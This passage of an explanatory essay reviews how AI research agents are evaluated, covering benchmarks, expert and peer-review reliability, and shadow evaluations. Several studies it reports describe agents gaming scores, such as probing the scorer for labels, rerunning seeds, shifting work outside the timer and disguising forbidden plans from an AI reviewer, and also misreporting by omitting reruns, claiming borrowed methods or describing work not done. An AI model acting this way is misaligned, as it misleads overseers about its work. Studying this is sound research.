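This would bring in jobs that nobody designed as tests. The sample still wouldn't be random, because somebody has to choose which jobs to save. Engineers may also mark down a good solution that differs from their own. According to the proposal, strategy documents and exploratory research would remain hard to grade. It suggests putting such work inside a larger task with a clearer goal, so that an agent has to set priorities well to succeed.

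Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* proposes using existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human solutions. An agent could similarly submit a paper to a conference and compete for its best-paper award. That would test a wider range of research skills, but each result would take months and depend on one set of judges.

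### What narrow suites are good for

These alternatives are slow or expensive, which is the main argument for keeping narrow suites. The 15 GPT-5 runs in ResearchGym cost an average of $4.31 each in model time, or about $65 in total, not counting the graphics processor. With a narrow suite, evaluators can repeat the same tasks with each new model and score them the same way. They can also change one thing at a time, as Garikaparthi and colleagues did when they gave the agent a hint.

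Failure on a narrow task can be very informative. In one ResearchGym run, an agent built on Claude Code kept waiting for a training run that had crashed. It checked the log at least six times over eight hours and noticed that the file had stopped changing, but decided that the output was probably delayed. An agent that does this can't run a long project unsupervised, however good its ideas are. This inference is sound only if the agent is at fault, so ResearchGym installs the necessary software in advance. Success is weaker evidence, because an agent that keeps its experiments running may still choose experiments that aren't worth running.

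## Scoring work that has no answer key

Narrow suites are easy to reuse mainly because a program scores the work. When no program can do that, testers can ask expert judges to rate the work, or submit it to blind peer review, in which the reviewers don't know who wrote it. A program gives consistent scores but measures only what somebody thought to program. People can credit a good idea that nobody anticipated, but they often disagree about which ideas are good.

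### Agents on measurable problems

Research agents have had some of their most impressive results on problems that a program can score. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described agents working on weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker model's partly wrong labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovers:

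share recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that is right 75 per cent of the time scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the two researchers only tuned existing ones.

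The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets that they had not used to develop it. Another of their methods worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's production training, the half-point gain was within the noise. They suspected they had adapted the method badly.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) set agents a wider range of problems. The agents had to retrain small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. Each benchmark result was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, and the method's overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on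 two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent can't score well by specialising in one benchmark.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours to develop each method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

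Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers who proposed the human methods never saw results, so they couldn't fix methods that failed. On three of the seven behaviours, no human method scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents also had more chances to be lucky, since their figure is the best of roughly 150 methods. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random error, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.0 for four methods, about the number that people proposed for each behaviour. Luck can't explain the improvement in the models, though, because the agents' leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

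The agents scored about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that each started from a researcher's proposal. In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, close to the 72 per cent of the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the two versions of Opus 4.8 may differ more in behaviour the audit doesn't cover.

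In both studies, people had chosen the problem and built the measure of success. Wen and colleagues expect designing such measures to become the bottleneck in alignment research.

### Gains that exist only in the score

A good measure is hard to design because agents find ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong study, agents could submit predictions to the scoring program as often as they liked. Some changed one prediction and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the result that scored highest by chance. On the coding dataset, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher.

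None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions prevented the tricks only when the limit was about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. The score of 0.97 may therefore be too high, and the results on new datasets are better evidence that the agents found something useful.

Chen and colleagues hid the test items and had an AI monitor check each method's code. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour.

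A gain can also be partly real but mostly the result of gaming. In another speedrun, testers asked Anthropic's Fable 5 to train a small network to recognise images from the standard CIFAR-10 collection with 94 per cent accuracy. The existing record was 1.98 seconds. The automatic timer showed an improvement of about 22 per cent. After the testers removed the tricks and reran the best program 200 times, the improvement was 7.6 per cent.

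Fable used several tricks. It did preparatory work before the timer started, as the fourth entrant in the eight-hour task had done. It waited 60 seconds before the timed part so that the processor could cool down and run faster, and it resubmitted programs in the hope of getting a faster machine. But it also found a real improvement, training on shrunken images first and enlarging them in stages. An overall improvement of 7.6 per cent was enough for a new record.

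Fable's working notes gave some clues to the gaming. In them, Fable called changes to the training method "genuine", but not the cooling trick or the search for a fast machine. But the notes were not reliable. In one run, Fable took credit for parts of the program that the testers had given it.

An agent can also pass a program's tests honestly and still produce work that is not ready to use. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 describes an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. It passed all of the original developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts by hand and judged that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and the staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had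 poor documentation.

METR's staff did not run those projects, and the sample was small. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a better test. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. They didn't know who or what had written each change.

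METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the software or didn't solve the problem.

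METR points out that this doesn't show the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the proportion may be different now.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI has warned that tests written for one particular change may reject a different solution that works, though METR found this on only one of the 27 problems it checked. Memorisation is probably a bigger concern. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that models have seen its problems or solutions in training.

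### Expert judges

For work that no program can score, psychologists often use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. She defined a product as creative to the extent that people who know the field independently agree that it is. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A scattered CAT*, list the main rules:

- Judges have experience in the field.
- They work alone and use their own idea of creativity, without training or a marking scheme.
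- They compare the products with each other, not with the best work in the field.
- Each judge sees the products in a different random order.
- When the task is new, they also rate qualities such as technical skill, so that researchers can check whether the creativity ratings measure anything separate.

Judges often agree well. The reliability of a panel's average rating is usually above 0.70 and sometimes above 0.90. In Amabile's 1982 study of collages made by children, it was 0.73 for psychologists and 0.88 for art teachers.

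These figures depend on the number of judges. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of k raters = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.5, the average of four raters' scores has a reliability of 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5), or 0.8. Reliability rises because averaging four ratings divides the error variance by four. Adding tasks makes a test more reliable for the same reason.

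A large panel can therefore look reliable even if its members hardly agree. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had 10 published poets and 106 students rate about 200 very short science-fiction poems. The students' average had a reliability of 0.94, higher than the poets' 0.83, but a panel of ten students would have reached only about 0.58. The formula gives a reliability of 0.33 for a single poet and 0.12 for a single student.

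Adding more students would not have made their ratings a substitute for the poets' ratings. The two groups' average ratings correlated only 0.22, or about 0.24 after correcting for unreliability. The students agreed somewhat with each other, but about something the poets didn't value. For short stories, experts' and novices' ratings have correlated 0.71, so the choice of judges matters more in some fields than in others.

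Experts don't always agree with each other or with other raters. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five haiku experts rated students' poems, but the reliability of their ratings was below 0.20 and the researchers left them out of the analysis. In *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, experts' ratings of pictures' creativity did not correlate significantly with those of two other groups, and correlated only weakly with those of a third.

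For AI research, the choice of experts could change which agent ranks first. Engineers might prefer an agent that produces reliable small improvements, while theorists might prefer one that proposes an odd explanation worth testing. The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that judges make independent errors, so a bigger panel won't correct a bias toward fluent writing that the judges share.

Judging is also expensive. If a report takes eight hours to produce and ten experts each spend an hour judging it, with everyone paid $150 an hour, the judging costs $1,500 and the report costs $1,200.

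### Two committees for the same paper

Scientists already judge each other's work through peer review. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how repeatable its decisions are by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment and re-examined it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

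| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two completed reviews | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of papers, but mostly on which to reject. About half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated its review. *The Review Lottery* (2026) suggests that ICLR has a similar problem. It uses ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees, and the simulated disagreement closely matches the 2021 figure.

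Cortes and Lawrence estimated that, after adjusting for how harsh each reviewer was, about half of the variation in a reviewer's scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. That would give one reviewer's score a reliability of 0.5 and the average of three reviewers' scores a reliability of 0.75. But the two committees' average scores had a correlation of only 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discussed the papers and influenced each other, so their errors were not independent.

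As a check, the committees' average scores from before the discussions in the 2021 experiment had a correlation of 0.575. If each average came from three reviewers, a single reviewer had a reliability of about 0.31, close to that of one poet. The conference would then need about nine reviewers per paper to get an average score with a reliability of 0.8.

Prize decisions are even less repeatable. In 2021 the two committees picked 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, but agreed on only three. If agents competed for a best-paper award, as has been proposed, a single win or loss would therefore show little about how good an agent is.

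Repeatable decisions could still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting references would agree perfectly. They compared the 2014 scores with citations seven years later and found a correlation of only 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which was not significant. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher-scoring ones tended to get more citations. Reviewers therefore seem better at spotting weak papers than at choosing between good ones. Range restriction may also partly explain the low correlation for accepted papers, because the conference had already rejected most of the low-scoring ones.

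People who know a paper well disagree about it too. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, the co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time.

### What an accepted AI paper shows

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers scored one of them high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The startup Intology later announced that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. The ACL acceptance is stronger evidence of quality because main conferences are usually more selective than workshops.

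An acceptance shows that a paper was good enough to persuade one set of reviewers. It is weaker evidence about the system if the developer submitted many papers. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 per cent chance of being accepted by the other. A developer who submits three papers of that standard has about a 38 per cent chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.851³), and one who submits ten has about an 80 per cent chance. These figures assume that the decisions are independent and that the papers are as good as a typical rejected NeurIPS paper, which many AI-written papers may not be.

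Outsiders often can't find out how many papers a developer submitted. In 2021, for example, NeurIPS kept reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them. Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three papers, but its staff had picked them from a larger number that the system wrote, so the result reflects people's research judgment as well as the system's. To measure a system's success rate, a developer would have to announce every submission in advance, choose papers by a fixed rule and report every decision.

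Reviewers also judge a paper mostly by its text. Ding and colleagues warn that a fabricated run or failed attempts can lie behind a good result in a finished manuscript, and reviewers may not see them. An AI system that writes convincing papers could therefore do better in peer review than its research deserves. Some evaluators instead ask the researchers who did the original project to grade an agent's attempt at it, since they know where the difficulties were.

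### AI judges

AI models can judge far more work than people can. They can match human ratings closely on narrow tasks, as Beaty and colleagues' Llama 2 scorer did for originality. They have agreed less closely with experts about research proposals, as measured by the TASTE benchmark. They also tend to favour longer answers, answers they read first, and text that resembles their own. Testers can reduce the effect of order by showing each pair of answers in both orders, but the other preferences are harder to correct for.

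Agents can also tailor their writing to the judge. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating, and in 8 of them an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that an AI reviewer would approve it. None of these methods reached the top three.

Even when no one cheats, selecting work by an AI judge's score makes the score less informative. In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues let agents proceed only with ideas that an AI judge considered novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. Because only the agents had to satisfy the judge, their higher scores are weak evidence that their ideas were more original. In the behavioural audit, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

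## Giving agents a whole research question

In the studies where agents did best, people had already turned the problem into a benchmark. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a benchmark by giving them the central question of a research paper that was not yet public. The team that wrote that paper then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original team without seeing that team's work.

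An agent can't have memorised an unpublished answer and can't find it on the web. The graders have also spent months on the question themselves, so they know it far better than most conference reviewers would.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour in language models. The agent had to find out whether a persona breaks down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other paper was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. They can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data change harmlessly.

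The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought were large enough. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop). It had six days, $3,000 of model credit, a separate allowance for graphics processors and full access to the web. It could also hand work to subagents, including one that reviewed the finished paper without seeing anything else.

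David Africa, who co-wrote the human personas paper, gave a score of 2 out of 6 ("reject") to the agent's version. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the TabPFN paper, gave a 1 ("strong reject") to the other agent's version. Both said the data was badly chosen and the writing was dense. The agents' papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty machines. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Each agent also produced a minor finding that interested its grader. In the personas run, for example, training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in general.

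### One run from start to finish

The TabPFN run shows how an agent can do competent engineering for six days and still make little progress on the question.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| By hour 14 | The agent has tried six ideas for an alarm, beginning with the most ambitious, and rejected them all after small experiments. It decides to write a paper arguing that no such alarm can work. |
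| Up to hour 116 | It repairs four rented machines that keep crashing because a directory is missing. It sends a draft to AI reviewers and starts ten rounds of revision, each ending in a "weak reject". A test on a second model seems to overturn its negative result, until it finds an error in the statistics. |
| Hour 116.5 | It declares the work finished, with 3.5 hours left. |
| Hour 119 | The researchers give it another 24 hours. |
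| Hour 142 | It submits the final paper. Its own reviewer still recommends a weak reject, and 59 per cent of the model credit is unspent. |

The agent made its most important decision with more than 100 hours left and never reconsidered it. In pilot runs, the researchers had seen agents commit too early, so they told this one to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough. The instruction didn't help. The personas agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

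Nguyen called the TabPFN agent's reasoning "proof by example", because it had tried a few signals inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed. He added that, in his experience, those signals don't work. So the agent was probably right about the ideas it tested, but it was wrong to generalise from them instead of looking for another.

Its own AI reviewer had warned it about this, objecting that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. It could have started a subagent with no memory of the failed ideas, but the agents rarely used subagents that way. The researchers concede that their design may have contributed, since it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure.

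Each agent used less than half of its model credit, although both could check their spending and the clock at any time. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work much more slowly.

### What the coauthors expected

Before the runs, twelve of the study's coauthors estimated the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. Their median estimate was 30 per cent, with individual estimates ranging from under 10 per cent to 95 per cent. If each paper had a 30 per cent chance, both would be rejected about half the time (0.7²), so the two rejections shouldn't change the typical coauthor's mind much.

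The predictions about behaviour were more informative, because several were wrong. Nine of the eleven who answered expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix, but none did. Seven expected agents to report results selectively, but the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look stronger. Subagents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. Ten of the twelve correctly expected agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, such as running experiments too small to be conclusive.

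### Doubts about the grading

Both graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a particular way. Scientists tend to favour ideas like their own, as *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found when 6,749 of them rated AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers. Africa wrote that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper", a comment he would have left out of a real review. He had also taken part in the prediction survey, and Stephan Rabanser, who was on the core team running the evaluation, co-wrote the human TabPFN paper.

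Even so, bias probably didn't decide the outcome. The agents' AI reviewers had no competing paper to defend, and they raised many of the same faults. Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas, so a preference for familiar approaches should have helped the agents at that stage. Kirgis and colleagues also published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the agents' work, but they held back the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs because the human paper was still unpublished.

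It is harder to tell how strict the graders were, because neither of them scored another person's answer to the same question. METR's software maintainers, by contrast, had also reviewed human-written changes.

Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The study's evidence about why they fail is better, because the same problems appeared in the two main runs, in two pilot runs and in a repeat of the TabPFN question with another model. But the people reading the logs had their own expectations. In an accompanying essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for thinking AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively soon. They recruited coauthors who disagree with them, and would like some of the core team in future studies to be "adversarial collaborators".

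### The scaffold, and the reason for the failure

Cong Lu, who helped create Sakana's AI Scientist, thinks a more restrictive scaffold would have easily solved some of these problems, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* news story. Kapoor replied that the team had tried to give the AI a fair chance, had extended the deadline, and was working on better scaffolds. Lu's criticism has some merit, since a bug in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run, and the agent lost some of its memory each time. But the personas run had only five resets and failed in much the same way.

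As a more direct check, the researchers repeated the TabPFN question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the scaffold OpenAI built for its own models. This time the software restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent tested its alarm on real shifts in data, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial ones, but its experiments were still too small and its paper contained nothing new. It also had the opposite problem with money, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing. So the weak research doesn't seem specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, although a scaffold designed for research might do better than OpenClaw or Codex.

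The coauthors disagree about what went wrong. Some think the agents lacked creativity or judgment, while others think they reasoned badly or suffered from "epistemic lock-in", meaning they couldn't abandon an early conclusion. Originality was the personas paper's highest mark, at 3 out of 4, so the scores don't support a simple lack of creativity. The graders liked the early hypotheses, and the agents' problems began when those hypotheses failed.

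Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a fresh agent the failed results at hour 14 and asking it to list ten new plans and pursue one. If it chose a good plan and followed it, the first agent was probably locked in. If it listed good plans but passed them over, the problem was more likely poor judgment, and if it listed no good plans, the problem was more likely a lack of creativity. The distinction matters because restarting agents regularly might fix lock-in but wouldn't supply ideas that the model can't produce.

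### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval also leaves the approach open, but it fixes the measure of success in advance so that nobody has to grade a paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must invent a post-training technique, a way of improving a language model after its initial training, that beats a strong existing method. As in the weak-to-strong study, the score is the share of a gap that the agent closes. Here the gap is between the existing method and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a 2026 technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

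Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but its technique slowed training. The figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only what the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

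Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention its own reruns at all. Both agents also presented borrowed or useless techniques as new in their reports.

Epoch then tried models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. Carrying out an idea was a bottleneck as well as finding one, as in ResearchGym, where telling an agent the main idea wasn't enough for it to succeed.

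In the full report, also titled *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers the title question with a plain "No". Owen reasons that full automation would require AI to carry out whole research projects, and these models failed at one. People would also have to check every result because the agents' reports were misleading, which removes much of the benefit of using them.

That is a reasonable answer to a question about full automation, but matching SDPO is a demanding test. Epoch chose a technique that had already worked, and human teams presumably try many that don't. If Epoch gave good researchers the same computing time and asked them for a new technique, some would probably fall short of SDPO too. Without their scores, the 15 per cent figure compares the agents only with one published success, not with a typical researcher.

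### Open problems in science

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) presents a larger benchmark, with 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. The problems came from ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to their own papers. In one problem, the agent has to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless. About half the problems are exploratory like this one, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question.

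Nobody has an answer to grade against, so the scientists listed conditions that any good follow-up would have to meet. The agents saw these conditions in advance. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then checked three things:

- **Integrity.** Does the reported work match the code and logs?
- **Completeness.** Are the required parts there?
- **Sufficiency.** Does the work meet the standard the scientist set?

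Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems with no time limit, and the software restarted them up to five times to review their work. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the paper described work that the agent hadn't done or contained numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed it.

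The two studies used different standards, which may explain why the shadow evaluation found almost no dishonesty. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents hiding or misrepresenting results. Lee and colleagues also failed submissions in which the paper, code and stated procedure didn't match. Nguyen noticed a mismatch of this kind in the TabPFN agent's paper, where the main text and an appendix described different versions of the alarm, so that paper might well have failed the stricter check.

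The score of zero out of 135 partly reflects strict marking, because a single failed item was enough to fail a submission. If a list had 30 items and the judge wrongly failed 2 per cent of them at random, a flawless paper would fail about 45 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰). Lee and colleagues averaged four gradings, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones. The judge was also one of the nine entrants, and it did best on integrity. AI judges tend to prefer text like their own, so the ranking of agents is less certain than the general result.

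### Newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned more shadow evaluations with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but don't appear to have published any by early December 2026. Other evaluations from the autumn suggest that newer models still fall short on open-ended work. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models missed the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents had 12 hours and could devise their own experiments and measures of success. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

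*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested experimental design separately and got a much better result. Each model chose experiments for eight fixed research problems and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. Opus 5.5 reached the score of the best human expert on each problem with 2.3 times less computing (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

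Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 4.8, the model used in the shadow evaluation, which may explain part of the difference. Opus 5.5's task was also easier in one respect, because every problem came with a score that showed whether the last experiment had helped, whereas the TabPFN agent had to decide for itself what would count as progress. Running Opus 5.5 on the TabPFN question would help show whether the model or the task mattered more.

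### What longer projects test, and what they cost

None of the three designs lets the agent choose its own question, but they cover much more of research than the eight-hour task does.

| Part of research | Eight-hour task | Shadow evaluation | InnovationEval | Into the Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming hypotheses | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes, within a set direction |
| Deciding what would count as evidence | No | Yes | No, the measure is fixed | In about half the problems |
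| Abandoning a failed line | After an hour or two | After days | After heavy use of computing | With no deadline |
| Writing up | No | Experts grade it | Epoch checks it but doesn't score it | An AI judge checks it against the logs |

This coverage takes a lot of time. Kapoor and Narayanan's team spent more than a hundred hours reading logs from a handful of runs, on top of the graders' time. The automated judge in Into the Unknown took about 28 minutes per submission, which made it practical for Lee and colleagues to evaluate 135 of them. But 15 problems is still about the minimum for repeatable scores if agents' strengths vary as much between research problems as people's do between practical tasks.

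The questions also go out of date. The human personas paper is now public, so future models may be trained on it. SDPO stopped being a fair test even sooner, because models trained on more recent data came out before Epoch finished writing up its results. Evaluators can keep finding unpublished papers, but then each generation of models gets different questions. If Opus 5 scored 4 out of 6 on a new paper, evaluators would also have to run Opus 4.8 on it to tell whether agents had improved or the question was easier.

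## Testing judgment about which research is worth doing

The TabPFN agent made its worst decision at hour 14, when it stopped looking for an alarm, and five days of competent engineering couldn't make up for it. Evaluators can test this kind of decision directly by showing a person or a model several research plans and asking which is best. Each answer takes minutes, compared with days for a shadow evaluation.

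Judgment is also the part of research that laboratories have delegated least to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

The difficulty is finding an answer key. Test developers have used experts' preferences, later citations and the results of experiments.

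### Agreeing with experts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models share experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. They started with 93 proposals that people had written for a fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have led to these proposals, and Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. One question was what research would help a company whose defences do well on benchmarks but fail against unfamiliar attacks.

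Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the results. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

Before these discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, when chance would give 50 per cent. Discussion didn't improve agreement with people outside the pair overall, which was 49 per cent afterwards. For judgments that researchers made with strong confidence, this agreement rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but each figure comes from fewer than 80 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance.

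Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they counted the confident researcher's preference as the correct answer.

The estimate of human performance comes from comparing the scores of two proposals, each scored by a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the first researcher. The higher-scoring proposal matched the answer key 77 per cent of the time. This rose to 83 per cent when the comparison included only pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were just 50 such pairs.

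A perfect judge of expert opinion wouldn't score 100 per cent on this test, because each answer is one person's view. Suppose every researcher has the same chance, q, of preferring the proposal that most experts would prefer, and that their errors are independent. Two researchers agree when both side with the majority or both go against it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 77 per cent, q is about 0.87, so a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score about 87 per cent.

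The best of the 19 models, Fable 5, scored 60 per cent and the worst scored about 41 per cent, which is roughly the range that luck would produce. On 92 pairs, scores from random guessing have a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, so the best and worst of 19 random guessers would typically score about 60 and 40 per cent.

There is some evidence that Fable 5's score wasn't just luck. When Baig and colleagues let the model reason for longer, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent, and from 46 to 58 per cent in a format where it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. But both results come from the same small set of pairs, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

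Part of the models' trouble came from an unusual instruction in the researchers' marking guide, which was not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models were given the guide too, but often judged proposals on how well they answered the question. Fable 5 matched the answer key on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If its overall 60 per cent came from the same set-up, it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals came from the same question. That is far fewer than guessing would give. Removing the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs.

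Anyone testing whether a model can recognise promising research should treat this as construct-irrelevant variance. The order of the proposals is a clearer example. Swapping two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, though Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

### Ten minutes per proposal

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals individually and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal. They also had to write comments in that time. Someone deciding whether to spend four months on a project would probably look up earlier work and ask a colleague who had tried something similar.

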